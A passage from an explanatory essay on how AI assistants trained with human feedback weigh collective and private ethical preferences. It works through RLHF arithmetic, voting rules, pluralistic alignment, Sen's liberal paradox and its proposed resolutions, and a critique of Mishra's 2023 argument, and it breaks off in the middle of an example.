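# Collective and private ethical preferences in AI systems that serve many users

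## What it means for an AI system to serve a group and each of its members

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude serves very many people from one trained model or a few related ones. Those people disagree about right and wrong, so the developer has to choose whose judgement the model should follow. The model can follow what a group judges right, such as the majority of the people the developer consulted, or what each user judges right within that user's own conversations. These judgements often agree. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied the conditions under which one system can respect both when they conflict.

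OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave, includes the example of a user who asks an assistant to "roast" her, that is, to insult her for her own amusement. The Model Spec has a policy against abuse, but OpenAI generally wants its models to put such a request above that policy. Suppose the user sees nothing wrong with a harsh roast, but 60% of the raters who compare possible replies prefer a gentle tease (answer A), and 40% prefer the harsh version she has in mind (answer B). Her wish is a private ethical preference, which is a moral preference about a matter that belongs to her own life, here what her own assistant says to her. The rule "follow the majority" turns the raters' views on the same matter into a collective preference for answer A.

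### Where the group and the individual enter

Developers bring group judgements into a model partly by showing people two answers to the same prompt, asking which is better, and training the model on their replies. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers have recruited many of these raters through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A majority of raters is therefore not a majority of users or of the public. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) add in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that raters' preferences can govern how a model treats people quite unlike them, especially when a developer deploys the same model around the world.

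People's values can also shape a model through written principles. In constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and a second language model uses it to pick the better of two answers, in place of human comparisons. Somebody still has to decide who writes the list. *Claude's Constitution*, written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values that Anthropic wants its model to have and plays a direct part in training. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed some passages where the two differed.

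A legislature can shape what an AI assistant tells people through the laws it passes, without taking part in the assistant's training. OpenAI's hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can switch off, forbid behaviour that would violate laws. Anthropic takes legal constraints into account in its more specific guidelines for Claude.

Individual users express their judgement mainly through instructions. Much of the Model Spec consists of defaults, which the model follows unless the user asks for something different. Users can override some defaults, such as objectivity, only by explicit instruction, while others, such as tone, can shift as the conversation develops. OpenAI rewrote much of the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.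 Standing instructions and the product's memory of earlier exchanges carry a user's wishes from one conversation to the next. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version has a subsection on how the model should use such memories to understand what a person wants.

People can also switch to a different product. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favors many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed on for its role, over one powerful system that follows the preferences of humanity as a whole. How much switching helps a user depends on whether the available products differ on the point she cares about.

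### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers train most assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with the comparisons just described and use them to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers by how much people will probably like them. They then adjust the policy, the assistant's rule for producing outputs, so that its answers score highly.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss under the name of Boltzmann rationality, is that the chance of choosing an option grows with the exponential of its value to the chooser. For two answers with scores r(A) and r(B), this gives

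P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The odds of choosing A over B are then exp(r(A) − r(B)). If 60% of raters prefer the gentle tease, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the fitted gap in reward is ln(1.5), about 0.405.

In the last step developers do not let the policy pursue the score without limit, because a model that strays too far from its starting point tends to exploit mistakes in the reward model. They subtract a penalty for departing from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a weight w. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and let p be the share of A after training. Training then looks for the p that maximises

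0.405p − w[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.405/w, so the odds of A are 1.5 to the power 1/w. With a weight of 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives the gentle tease 98% of the time. With a weight of 1, it does so 60% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that users who make this request are divided the same way as the raters.

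| Penalty weight | Odds of A to B | Share of replies that are A | Users who get the reply they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 58 to 1 | 98% | about 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 54% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 52% |

A modest majority among raters can thus lead the system to give nearly everyone the majority's answer, and the size of the effect depends on a technical setting that the raters never saw. Raising the weight restores the minority's answer but distributes it at random, so it often goes to users who don't want it, and slightly fewer users are satisfied than before. The policy can satisfy more than 60% of users in this example only if its answers depend on who is asking.

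The figure of 60% could also reflect different kinds of disagreement. Each rater may waver, picking A six times out of ten, or six raters in ten may always pick A while the other four always pick B. The fitted gap is 0.405 in both cases. Conitzer and colleagues explain that RLHF methods assume a single true reward function, which people's choices reflect with some noise. This assumption fits the wavering raters but not the divided ones. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) criticises fitting models to an average preference because it discards the information in the variation between people.

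A model learns to follow a user's request only to the extent that raters, or the people who write its principles, favour answers that comply. In the example, the user said in her prompt what she wanted, and most of the raters who saw her request still preferred the tease. Her power to instruct the model therefore depends on other people's judgements, and they can grant her less of it for some requests than for others.

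### Private and external preferences

Whether the 60% ought to decide depends partly on what their preference is about. Some of them may not want to hear harsh jokes themselves. Others may think that nobody should hear them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the second kind an external preference, a preference about how other people live or what they are given. A click on answer A records both kinds in the same way.

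John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument for leaving such matters to the person concerned. Under Mill's harm principle, people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Gabriel and colleagues explain that harm here means injury to particular people, or a setback to important interests in which they have rights, so mere disapproval does not count. They note that several commentators on AI have implicitly relied on the principle, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has called for "broad bounds set by society" with user choice inside them. On this view, the user can decide about the roast but is not entitled to help with harassing a colleague, because that would harm someone else.

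In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin argued that adding up preferences can fail to treat people as equals, even though each person seems to count for one. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many residents who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their support, he argued, the swimmers' wishes weigh more than the theatregoers' merely because other people think well of swimmers. How much a person's wishes count would then depend on what the neighbours think of that person. Likewise, in the case of the roast, if raters' views about what she should hear can outvote her, her wish counts for less because others think less of it.

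The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that nobody is counted twice in such a vote. The resident who admires athletes casts one vote, as does each swimmer, and throwing out the admirer's vote would mean not counting that resident at all. Hart seems right that nobody is counted twice, but Dworkin's point still holds as a narrower claim about which questions a group should vote on at all. That claim is more relevant to an assistant's private conversations.

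A harder objection is that the line between private and external preferences is unclear, because almost anything a person does affects somebody. A user who enjoys cruel jokes in private may start telling them in company, and a request for insults may come from someone in real distress, whose family would bear the consequences. Somebody has to decide which of these effects count as harm. Gabriel and colleagues also ask who decides on the rules and on what basis, and they answer that the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation. This is reasonable, but it lets the group draw the boundary around each member's private choices. A majority that disapproves of roasts could get its way by classing them as harmful. The distinction is still useful in clear cases, but it cannot by itself settle cases where people disagree about whether a preference is private or external.

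### Which collective?

"What the group judges right" is also less definite than it sounds, because it depends on both the people and the rule used to combine their preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options: four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
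- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and passes its votes on. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at head-to-head contests. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, which is a circle. The rule drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B, and B comes first.

Each option wins under one of the rules, even though everyone's preferences stay the same. A developer who claims to follow "the public's values" has therefore chosen a rule, knowingly or not.

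With only two options, these three rules all reduce to a simple majority, but a majority is not necessarily a consensus across groups. Suppose 90% of one community and 30% of another of equal size prefer the gentle tease. It has 60% support overall, but most of the second community opposes it. If the figures are 62% and 58%, overall support is still 60%, but most people in both communities prefer it. A rule based only on the total gives the same result in both cases, while a rule that requires majority support in every group accepts the tease only in the second.

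Unanimity is the most demanding standard, but the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that following even unanimous preferences can conflict with leaving people to decide their own private matters. This is surprising because it is hard to see who could complain when a group does what every member prefers. A government is a different kind of collective. Its decisions bind people who voted against it and may depart from what most citizens want on a given question. They also apply only within its borders, while the same model answers people outside them. Gabriel and colleagues warn that society "is not a monolith" and includes people who never use the technology, so an argument that establishes the authority of one of these collectives does not carry over to the others.

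### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to make models reflect disagreement instead of averaging it away. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model reflects a particular perspective or set of values when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

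Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Overton pluralism requires the reply to cover the positions that people actually defend: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep the present access. A test of steerable pluralism might be whether a model told to put people with limited mobility first really reasons from that priority. Under distributional pluralism, if residents split 50, 30 and 20% among the three positions, the model's answers should split the same way.

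Under all three forms, someone must first decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may steer towards, or which population the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in each case. The forms also differ in what they offer the individual. In the roast example, the policy with a penalty weight of 1 matches the raters' 60/40 division exactly, so it is distributionally pluralistic with respect to them, yet it satisfies the fewest users of any policy in the table. Matching a population is a sensible aim for a model that simulates an opinion survey but a poor one for an assistant serving a single person, and steerability comes closer to what that person needs.

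Even steerability falls short of personalisation, which changes a model's behaviour to fit the individual user. A model may represent "people who enjoy harsh humour" very well and still misjudge what a particular user finds funny. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat personalisation as a related aim with its own test of success. Predicting one user's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents the disagreements of a population, and a system that represents those disagreements perfectly may still misjudge that user's preferences.

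## Two readers and one book: Sen's theorem on unanimity and private choice

A common complaint about majority rule is that it lets people interfere in each other's private lives. If a resident wants pink bedroom walls and most of the town prefers white, a vote will make them white. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that this problem applies to much more than majority rule. Even a group that insists only on doing what all its members agree on can interfere in private choices.

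### One copy of the book

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel whose British publisher had stood trial for obscenity in 1960. Either Prude reads it, or Lewd does, or nobody does. Prude would like nobody to read it, but if somebody must, she would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy it even more if Prude had to. Their rankings, from best to worst, are:

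- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads.
- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads.

Sen looked for a rule that turns such rankings into a collective preference and meets three conditions. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to give an answer whatever rankings people have. The Pareto condition requires that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group must not choose the less preferred one. Minimal liberalism requires the group's choice to respect the protected spheres of at least two people. A person's protected sphere consists of one or more pairs of outcomes that differ only in that person's private matters, and that person's preference is meant to decide between the outcomes in each pair.

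Lewd's sphere contains the pair "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads", which differ only in what Lewd does. He would rather read, so the group must rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads". Prude's sphere contains "Prude reads" and "nobody reads". She would rather not read, so the group must rank "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", Prude because she wants to protect Lewd and Lewd because he wants to annoy Prude. The Pareto condition therefore puts "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", and the group's ranking goes round in a circle:

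Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads > Lewd reads.

Whatever the group chooses, one of the conditions tells against it.

The general proof builds the same kind of circle from any two protected spheres. Suppose Ann's preference decides between x and y, and Bob's decides between z and w. A rule with unrestricted domain has to cope with the following rankings, among others:

- Ann: w, x, y, z.
- Bob: y, z, w, x.

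Ann prefers x to y and Bob prefers z to w, so the group must agree with each of them on that pair. Everyone in the group, including Ann and Bob, prefers y to z and w to x. The group then has to rank x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. If Ann's pair and Bob's pair share an outcome, as in the story of the book, this circle has three steps instead of four.

Sen required only that the group's ranking contain no circles, which is less than Kenneth Arrow had required in his earlier impossibility theorem. It is hard to require less, because the absence of circles is exactly what guarantees that any finite set of options contains one that no other option beats, as Sakamoto (2024) explains in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*.

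### Two copies of the book

It is tempting to blame the shortage of books. With a single copy, Prude can keep the novel from Lewd by taking it herself. If she chooses first she will do so, because otherwise Lewd will read it, and both of them will like the result better than if he had. A second copy removes this way out. Each of them can now read or not, whatever the other does, which makes four outcomes. From best to worst:

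- Prude: nobody reads, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, both read.
- Lewd: both read, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, nobody reads.

Points can represent these rankings. Prude loses one point if she reads the book and two if Lewd does. Lewd gains one point if he reads it and two if Prude does. Each cell lists Prude's points first.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | −3, 3 | −1, 2 |
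| Prude does not read | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other does, Prude is a point better off not reading and Lewd is a point better off reading. When they decide for themselves, only Lewd reads, so Prude gets −2 and Lewd gets 1. If only Prude read, she would get −1 and Lewd would get 2, which is better for both. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both confessed. It no longer matters who chooses first, because Lewd will read in any case.

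Each person's sphere now contains two pairs of outcomes, one for each choice the other person could make. These spheres and the Pareto condition together rule out all four outcomes.

| Outcome | Why the group may not choose it |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads | Lewd would rather read, and his reading is his own affair |
| Both read | Prude would rather not read, and her reading is her own affair |
| Only Lewd reads | Both would rather that only Prude read |
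| Only Prude reads | Prude would rather not read, and Lewd would rather read |

Each reader assigns two points to what the other reads. This is an external preference in Dworkin's sense, and the conflict depends on how strong it is. Suppose the figure is e instead of two. If only Prude reads the book, Prude gets −1 and Lewd gets e. If only Lewd reads it, Prude gets −e and Lewd gets 1. Both prefer the first result exactly when e is greater than 1, which means each cares more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. If e is 0.5, each still cares what the other reads, but there is no outcome that both prefer to the result of private choice.

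Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, considers the extreme case in which e is zero, where each person's welfare depends only on that person's own part of the world. A society can then give everyone complete freedom over that part without conflict. He explains why this is rare with Sen's own example of a choice that should be free, whether to sleep on one's back or belly. A man who snores on his back affects his wife, and a hospital patient's sleeping position can matter to the nurse.

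### Hoping for less meddling

The economist Julian Blau proposed in 1975 that the trouble comes from "meddlesome" preferences, roughly those that are stronger about another person's private affairs than about one's own. He could define this without measuring strength of feeling. Prude ranks "only Prude reads" between "nobody reads" and "only Lewd reads", so compared with nobody reading, Lewd reading the book must matter more to her than reading it herself. Blau showed that with two people, Sen's circle can arise only if both are meddlesome, so one tolerant person is enough to prevent it.

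Craven (1982), in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, treated liberalism as a link between people's preferences instead of a set of rights. A liberal adopts the other person's preference about that person's own affairs. Craven found that such links also make majority voting more likely to produce a winner. If three people rank three options and all combinations of rankings are equally likely, the chance that no option beats both others is 1 in 18. It falls to 1 in 27 when one person is liberal towards a second on one pair of options and the third is liberal towards the first on a different pair.

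Sen was sympathetic to this line of thought, and ended his 1970 paper by suggesting that liberty may depend less on rules for collective choice than on people's coming to respect each other's personal choices. But as a reply to the theorem, it gives up unrestricted domain, and the people who most need protection are those whose neighbours do meddle. This problem is more serious on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, which holds that people are not free if they depend on the goodwill of others. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List 2004) argues that Pettit's account faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that its supporters cannot easily escape it by restricting people's preferences.

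### Rights that people can give up

If the rule must handle preferences about other people's choices, perhaps the rights need changing. Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that such rights can conflict with each other even without the Pareto condition. In his example, two neighbours can each paint their house white or yellow. The conformist wants the houses to match, and the nonconformist wants them to differ. If both houses are white, the nonconformist has a right to switch to yellow. The conformist then has a right to follow, after which the nonconformist has a right to return to white, and so does the conformist. Every outcome therefore violates someone's right to choose a colour. Sen's theorem avoids this complication because minimal liberalism can give each person control over a single pair of outcomes.

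Gibbard considered protecting only unconditional wishes, such as a wish for a white house whatever the neighbour does, which resolves the house example. *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox* (Dougherty and Edward, 2022) defines a notion of unconditional preferences that rules out circles as long as the group does not also apply the Pareto condition. Protecting only unconditional wishes does not help with the book, because the two readers' wishes are already unconditional. Whatever the other does, Prude never wants to read it and Lewd always wants to.

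Gibbard's answer to the full problem was that a person's right stops binding the group if using it would lead, through other people's rights or unanimous preferences, to an outcome that person likes no better than the one the right was supposed to avoid.

If there are two copies of the book, Prude has a right to change "only Prude reads" to "nobody reads", but Lewd then has a right to change that to "only Lewd reads". Prude likes this outcome less than reading the book alone, so she gives up that first right. Lewd has a right to change "only Prude reads" to "both read", but Prude can then change that to "only Lewd reads". Lewd also likes this outcome less than "only Prude reads", so he gives up his right to make the first change. Their remaining rights still exclude "nobody reads" and "both read", and the Pareto condition excludes "only Lewd reads", so the group can choose "only Prude reads".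 *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes this approach as reformulating the liberal principle, which leaves the Pareto condition and unrestricted domain in force.

The result resembles a contract in which Prude promises to read the book if Lewd promises not to. People often make deals about their rights, and a liberalism that forbade such deals would be odd. Prude and Lewd have not made one, but Gibbard's rule still treats their rights as waived because of how they rank the outcomes.

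Sen pointed out in later work that a real contract would have its own problem. Each of them would still gain by breaking it, Prude by leaving her copy unopened and Lewd by reading his in secret. To enforce the bargain, somebody would have to supervise what two adults read at home, which would intrude on private choice. Gardner (1980) raised a further difficulty about honesty by modelling the choice as a game in which people report their preferences to a rule that meets Gibbard's condition and the Pareto condition. Strategic reports need not produce the same result as honest ones, whether people act separately or form coalitions. A rule that infers waivers from people's rankings is especially exposed to this, because the preferences people report determine which rights they keep.

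### Rights as permission to act

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick rejected Sen's picture of rights, in which a right ranks outcomes for the group. He argued that people fix certain features of the world by exercising their rights, and that any collective choice is among the possibilities that remain. If Prude puts her copy aside and Lewd opens his, "only Lewd reads" is the one possibility left, so the group has nothing to decide and the contradiction disappears.

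Both readers still think another outcome would have been better. Nozick can reply that they were free to bargain and that nobody wronged them if they didn't. This is reasonable, but it settles the conflict in favour of rights by denying unanimous preferences any authority over matters that rights already cover. Someone who cares about the Pareto condition loses just as much as under Sen's own solution.

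Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1991), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, developed the idea of rights as permitted actions into a formal alternative based on game forms. A game form lists what each person may do and what results from each combination of actions, without including anyone's preferences. To show why Sen's version is inadequate, they described two people who each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing what the other will wear. One of them would most like both shirts to be white, but least wants to wear white while the other wears blue. He wears blue to avoid that outcome, and the other person wears white. He would now prefer the outcome in which he wears white too, which differs only in the color of his own shirt. By Sen's test the actual outcome fails to respect his protected sphere, even though he chose his shirt without interference.

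This example seems to show that a person can exercise a right without getting the outcome they prefer. Sen (1983) defended his view by arguing that liberty also includes getting what one would have chosen when someone else has to make the choice. A doctor who gives an unconscious patient the treatment the patient would have wanted respects the patient's liberty, although the patient does nothing. Sugden (1985), in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice*, replied that this defence fails and that Sen's theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty, a criticism he shared with Nozick and several others. Neither account covers every case. The shirt example is useful for thinking about actions, but permission to act is of little use to someone who is unconscious.

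The choice between these accounts matters less to the conflict with unanimity than it might seem. The table of points for two copies is already a game form with preferences added. Each person may read or not, each does what they want, and both would prefer a different result. Gaertner and colleagues themselves also raised the question of how a society decides which actions to permit, and Sen took it up in his reply to them. A society can hardly decide this without looking at outcomes. For example, a rule against smoking in a crowded room makes sense only because other people would breathe the smoke.

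Describing the situation differently has not removed the conflict either. When Lewd opens the book, Prude may see a man being corrupted, while Lewd sees entertainment. According to the science website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung recently proved that individual rights can still clash with the Pareto condition even when such differences in perspective are taken into account. Some had hoped that allowing for them would soften Sen's paradox.

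### When unanimity should not decide

Sen himself concluded that the Pareto condition should sometimes give way. He developed the argument in *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), where he pointed out that people can have a preference without wanting it to count. Prude may wish that Lewd would not read the book and still accept that it is none of her business. She can then ask the group to ignore that wish when it works out what everyone wants. Sen proved that if at least one person in the group respects everyone else's rights in this way, a Pareto condition that applies only to the preferences people want counted does not conflict with minimal liberalism.

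If neither Prude nor Lewd is willing to withhold any preferences, a group that protects their rights has to overrule a preference they share. The best argument for overruling it is that they share it only because each cares whether the other reads the book. If we remove the two points that each attaches to the other's reading in the two-copy version, "only Lewd reads" is worth 0 to Prude and 1 to Lewd, and "only Prude reads" is worth −1 to Prude and 0 to Lewd. Both then prefer that only Lewd reads, which is the outcome of private choice, so as far as their own lives are concerned, each does better if they are left alone.

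The calculation is less convincing where people's wishes do not separate neatly. The conformist cares whether the houses match, and nobody can divide that into one wish about his own house and another about his neighbour's. Somebody would also have to judge people's motives, which a ranking does not reveal. Prude might have ranked the outcomes as she did because she is a busybody, or because she knows the book would upset a vulnerable friend.

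Some scholars would give up the rights instead. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take conflicts with the Pareto condition as a reason to reject liberal rights, along with any other principle of fairness that does not reduce to people's welfare. Sakamoto cites their 2001 proof that no way of ranking outcomes that departs from welfare can satisfy both the Pareto condition and a continuity requirement. This result is important for anyone who already thinks that only welfare matters, but it gives others no independent reason to let Lewd's wish to embarrass Prude decide what she reads.

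### Voting on what is true or right

Groups vote on claims as well as on outcomes. A committee may have to decide whether a forecast is correct, or a parliament whether a practice is wrong. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that the same conflict arises in votes on claims. In one of its examples, half of a committee are experts on carbon dioxide emissions, and the committee lets them settle whether emissions are above a certain threshold. It lets the other half, who are experts on the effects of such emissions, settle whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. The committee has also promised to respect any unanimous judgement.

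| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, there will be warming | There will be warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on emissions | True | False | False |
| Experts on the effect of emissions | False | True | False |
| Committee | True | True | False |

Every member's judgements are consistent. Yet the committee has to accept that emissions are above the threshold and that this would cause warming, while denying that there will be any warming.

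Dietrich and List also retell the story of the book in terms of what people want to be true, again with two copies. Lewd wants to read the book and Prude doesn't. Both want it to be true that if Lewd reads it, Prude does too. Lewd thinks this would add to his fun, while Prude in this version wants to know what Lewd has been exposed to. If the group respects both people's rights and their agreement on the conditional, it has to want Lewd to read, Prude not to read, and Prude to read if Lewd does.

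Both examples involve a relation that Dietrich and List call conditional dependence. Two claims are conditionally dependent if some set of background claims is compatible with each of them, or its denial, separately but not with both together. In the committee example, the background claim "there will be no warming" is compatible with "emissions are above the threshold" and with "if they are, there will be warming", but not with both together.

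For the proof, suppose one member has the right to settle the claim p and another has the right to settle q. The first accepts p and the background, the second accepts q and the background, and everyone else accepts one of these two combinations. Each member's judgements are consistent. But the rights commit the group to p and q, and unanimity commits it to the background, which is inconsistent with p and q together. So if every two claims on a group's agenda depend on each other in this way, no rule that accepts all consistent judgements can both respect unanimity and give even two people such a right.

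Sen's theorem is a special case where the claims have the form "x is preferable to y" and the inconsistency is the circle. The result also holds for rights that belong to groups instead of individuals, even if a group can use its right only when all its members agree.

The ways to avoid this conflict are close to those for preferences. It is enough for one member to defer to the others on their own subjects. If one expert on emissions accepted the other half's view of what emissions would do, that expert would have to predict warming, and the committee would no longer be unanimous against it. It is also enough for one person to be tolerant, in the sense of having no opinion that could conflict with how others use their rights. Otherwise the group has to limit different people's rights to unconnected subjects. Dietrich and List compare this with giving everyone their own Robinson Crusoe island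 and regard such cases as rare.

They also point out that choosing between rights and unanimity is a different kind of question when the claims are factual. How much weight liberty deserves is a moral question, but a committee that wants to know about the climate should use whichever rule is more likely to give the right answer. That depends on how competent the members are and whether they form their judgements independently.

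We have good reason to distrust the unanimous verdict in their example, because each half of the committee denies warming based on a claim that the other half knows more about. Unanimity can mislead in the same way when people face risks. Two people may both welcome a bet only because each expects to win it. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) proves for a broad class of preferences that a planner who always follows unanimous preferences must completely ignore at least one person, unless there is some set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible.

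## The 2023 argument that training on human feedback cannot respect every user's private ethics

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra applied Sen's theorem to RLHF. He concluded that there is no unique voting procedure that would align a model with everyone democratically, and that a model aligned with the values of all individuals will always violate some user's private ethical preferences. He took the second conclusion to mean that RLHF cannot achieve universal alignment, in which one model's behaviour fits the values of all its users. The preprint is still commonly cited, including in the 2026 survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* by Halpern, Micha and colleagues. The theorems Mishra relies on are sound, but the preprint's examples contain errors, and its second conclusion is stronger than Sen's theorem supports.

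Mishra treats raters as voters. Each rater ranks a model's possible outputs, a rule combines the rankings into one, and the developer trains the model to produce the outputs ranked highest. A developer who wants this process to be democratic will want the rule to meet certain conditions. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, shows that some sets of attractive conditions are incompatible. Mishra relies on Arrow's theorem for the first conclusion and on Sen's for the second.

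### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which he first published in 1950, is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists five conditions. Two of them, unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition, are familiar from Sen's theorem. The other three are:

- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a circle.
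- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences the group always adopts.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five. The rankings in Mishra's voting example happen to have the pattern that drives the proof.

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
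|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
| 45% | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 1 |
| 25% | Output 3 | Output 1 | Output 2 |

By the Pareto condition, when all the raters agree on how to rank two outputs, the group ranks them that way. Suppose that whenever the first two blocs, with 75% of the raters, agree, the group follows them whatever the third bloc prefers. Both prefer output 2 to output 3, so the group ranks 2 above 3. If the group ranks 1 above 3, the 30% bloc gets its way against everyone else, because nobody outside it prefers 1 to 3. If the group does not rank 1 above 3, it has to rank 2 above 1, and then the 45% bloc gets its way against everyone else.

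In both cases, a smaller bloc has decided the ranking of two outputs on its own. Because of independence, it would win on that pair whatever anyone thought of the remaining output, and Arrow showed that a bloc with this power over one pair has it over every pair. The same reasoning applies each time the bloc is split, until a single person has this power and is therefore a dictator.

### The voting example

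Mishra uses the table to show, correctly, that the winner depends on the voting rule, but wrongly names output 1 as the winner under plurality. Plurality picks the option with the most first places, which is output 2 with 45%. Output 1 wins under a runoff. Output 3 has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its supporters prefer output 1 to output 2, and output 1 wins by 55% to 45%.

Head-to-head votes produce no winner. Output 1 beats output 2 by 55% to 45%, output 2 beats output 3 by 75% to 25%, and output 3 beats output 1 by 70% to 30%. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. The 23 voters in the example from Conitzer and colleagues also produce a Condorcet cycle, although each voter has a consistent ranking.

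The mix-up about plurality does not undermine Mishra's first conclusion, since each of these rules breaks one of Arrow's conditions here. If all raters move output 3 to last place without changing their minds about 1 and 2, output 1 gets 55% of the first places and plurality now ranks it above output 2, which breaks independence. The runoff also breaks independence. If all raters instead move output 2 to last place, output 3 gets 70% of the first places and defeats output 1, although nobody has changed their mind about 1 and 3. Head-to-head voting respects independence but produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

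A developer can have good reasons for picking one of the remaining rules over another. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against naively reading Arrow's theorem as showing that democracy with direct public input is untenable. They argue that the properties a rule needs depend on the decision. Choosing the best way to explain a maths problem, for example, differs from choosing the best way to discuss a conspiracy theory. They also cite the political theorist David Miller's view that the Borda count often works well, while key moral decisions might call for majority rule. Mishra recommends that developers should have to disclose their rule, which would let outsiders judge the reasons for choosing it.

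### Party X

Mishra illustrates the use of Sen's theorem with a story about a "party X", in which two raters, A and B, rank three outputs. A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and B ranks them 2, 3, 1. A decides between outputs 1 and 3, and B decides between outputs 2 and 3.

This example does not produce the intended contradiction. A prefers output 3 to output 1, and B prefers output 2 to output 3. The two raters agree only that 3 is better than 1, and A's right already requires the group to rank 3 above 1. The group can therefore rank the outputs 2, 3, 1 and choose output 2, which respects both raters' rights and the Pareto condition.

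To get Sen's circle, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. Both raters would then prefer 1 to 2, and the group would have to put 2 above 3, 3 above 1, and 1 above 2. But in the story, B likes output 1 least. Lewd had a reason for the equivalent ranking, because he most wanted Prude to read the book.

Correcting B's ranking would still leave a more serious problem. Protected spheres cover only private matters, but the outputs in this example come from a shared model. If the group replaces output 3 with output 1, it changes what both A and B receive. Sen's proof does not depend on what the outcomes are, so it would still work if we simply let each rater decide between some pair of shared outputs. But we would have no reason to give raters that power, since A's claim to decide what A's own assistant says does not extend to B's.

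### Two users with their own assistants

Sen's theorem applies properly only if the outcomes specify what each user's assistant does. Suppose Ruth and Leo each have an assistant that is either strict or permissive in how it talks about sex. Ruth finds frank talk about sex degrading, but she would rather put up with a permissive assistant herself than have Leo use one. Leo would like a permissive assistant, but he thinks Ruth needs one more than he does. They rank the outcomes as Prude and Lewd do when there are two copies of the book.

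| Ruth's assistant | Leo's assistant | Place in Ruth's ranking | Place in Leo's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | First | Fourth |
| Permissive | Permissive | Fourth | First |
| Strict | Permissive | Third | Third |
| Permissive | Strict | Second | Second |

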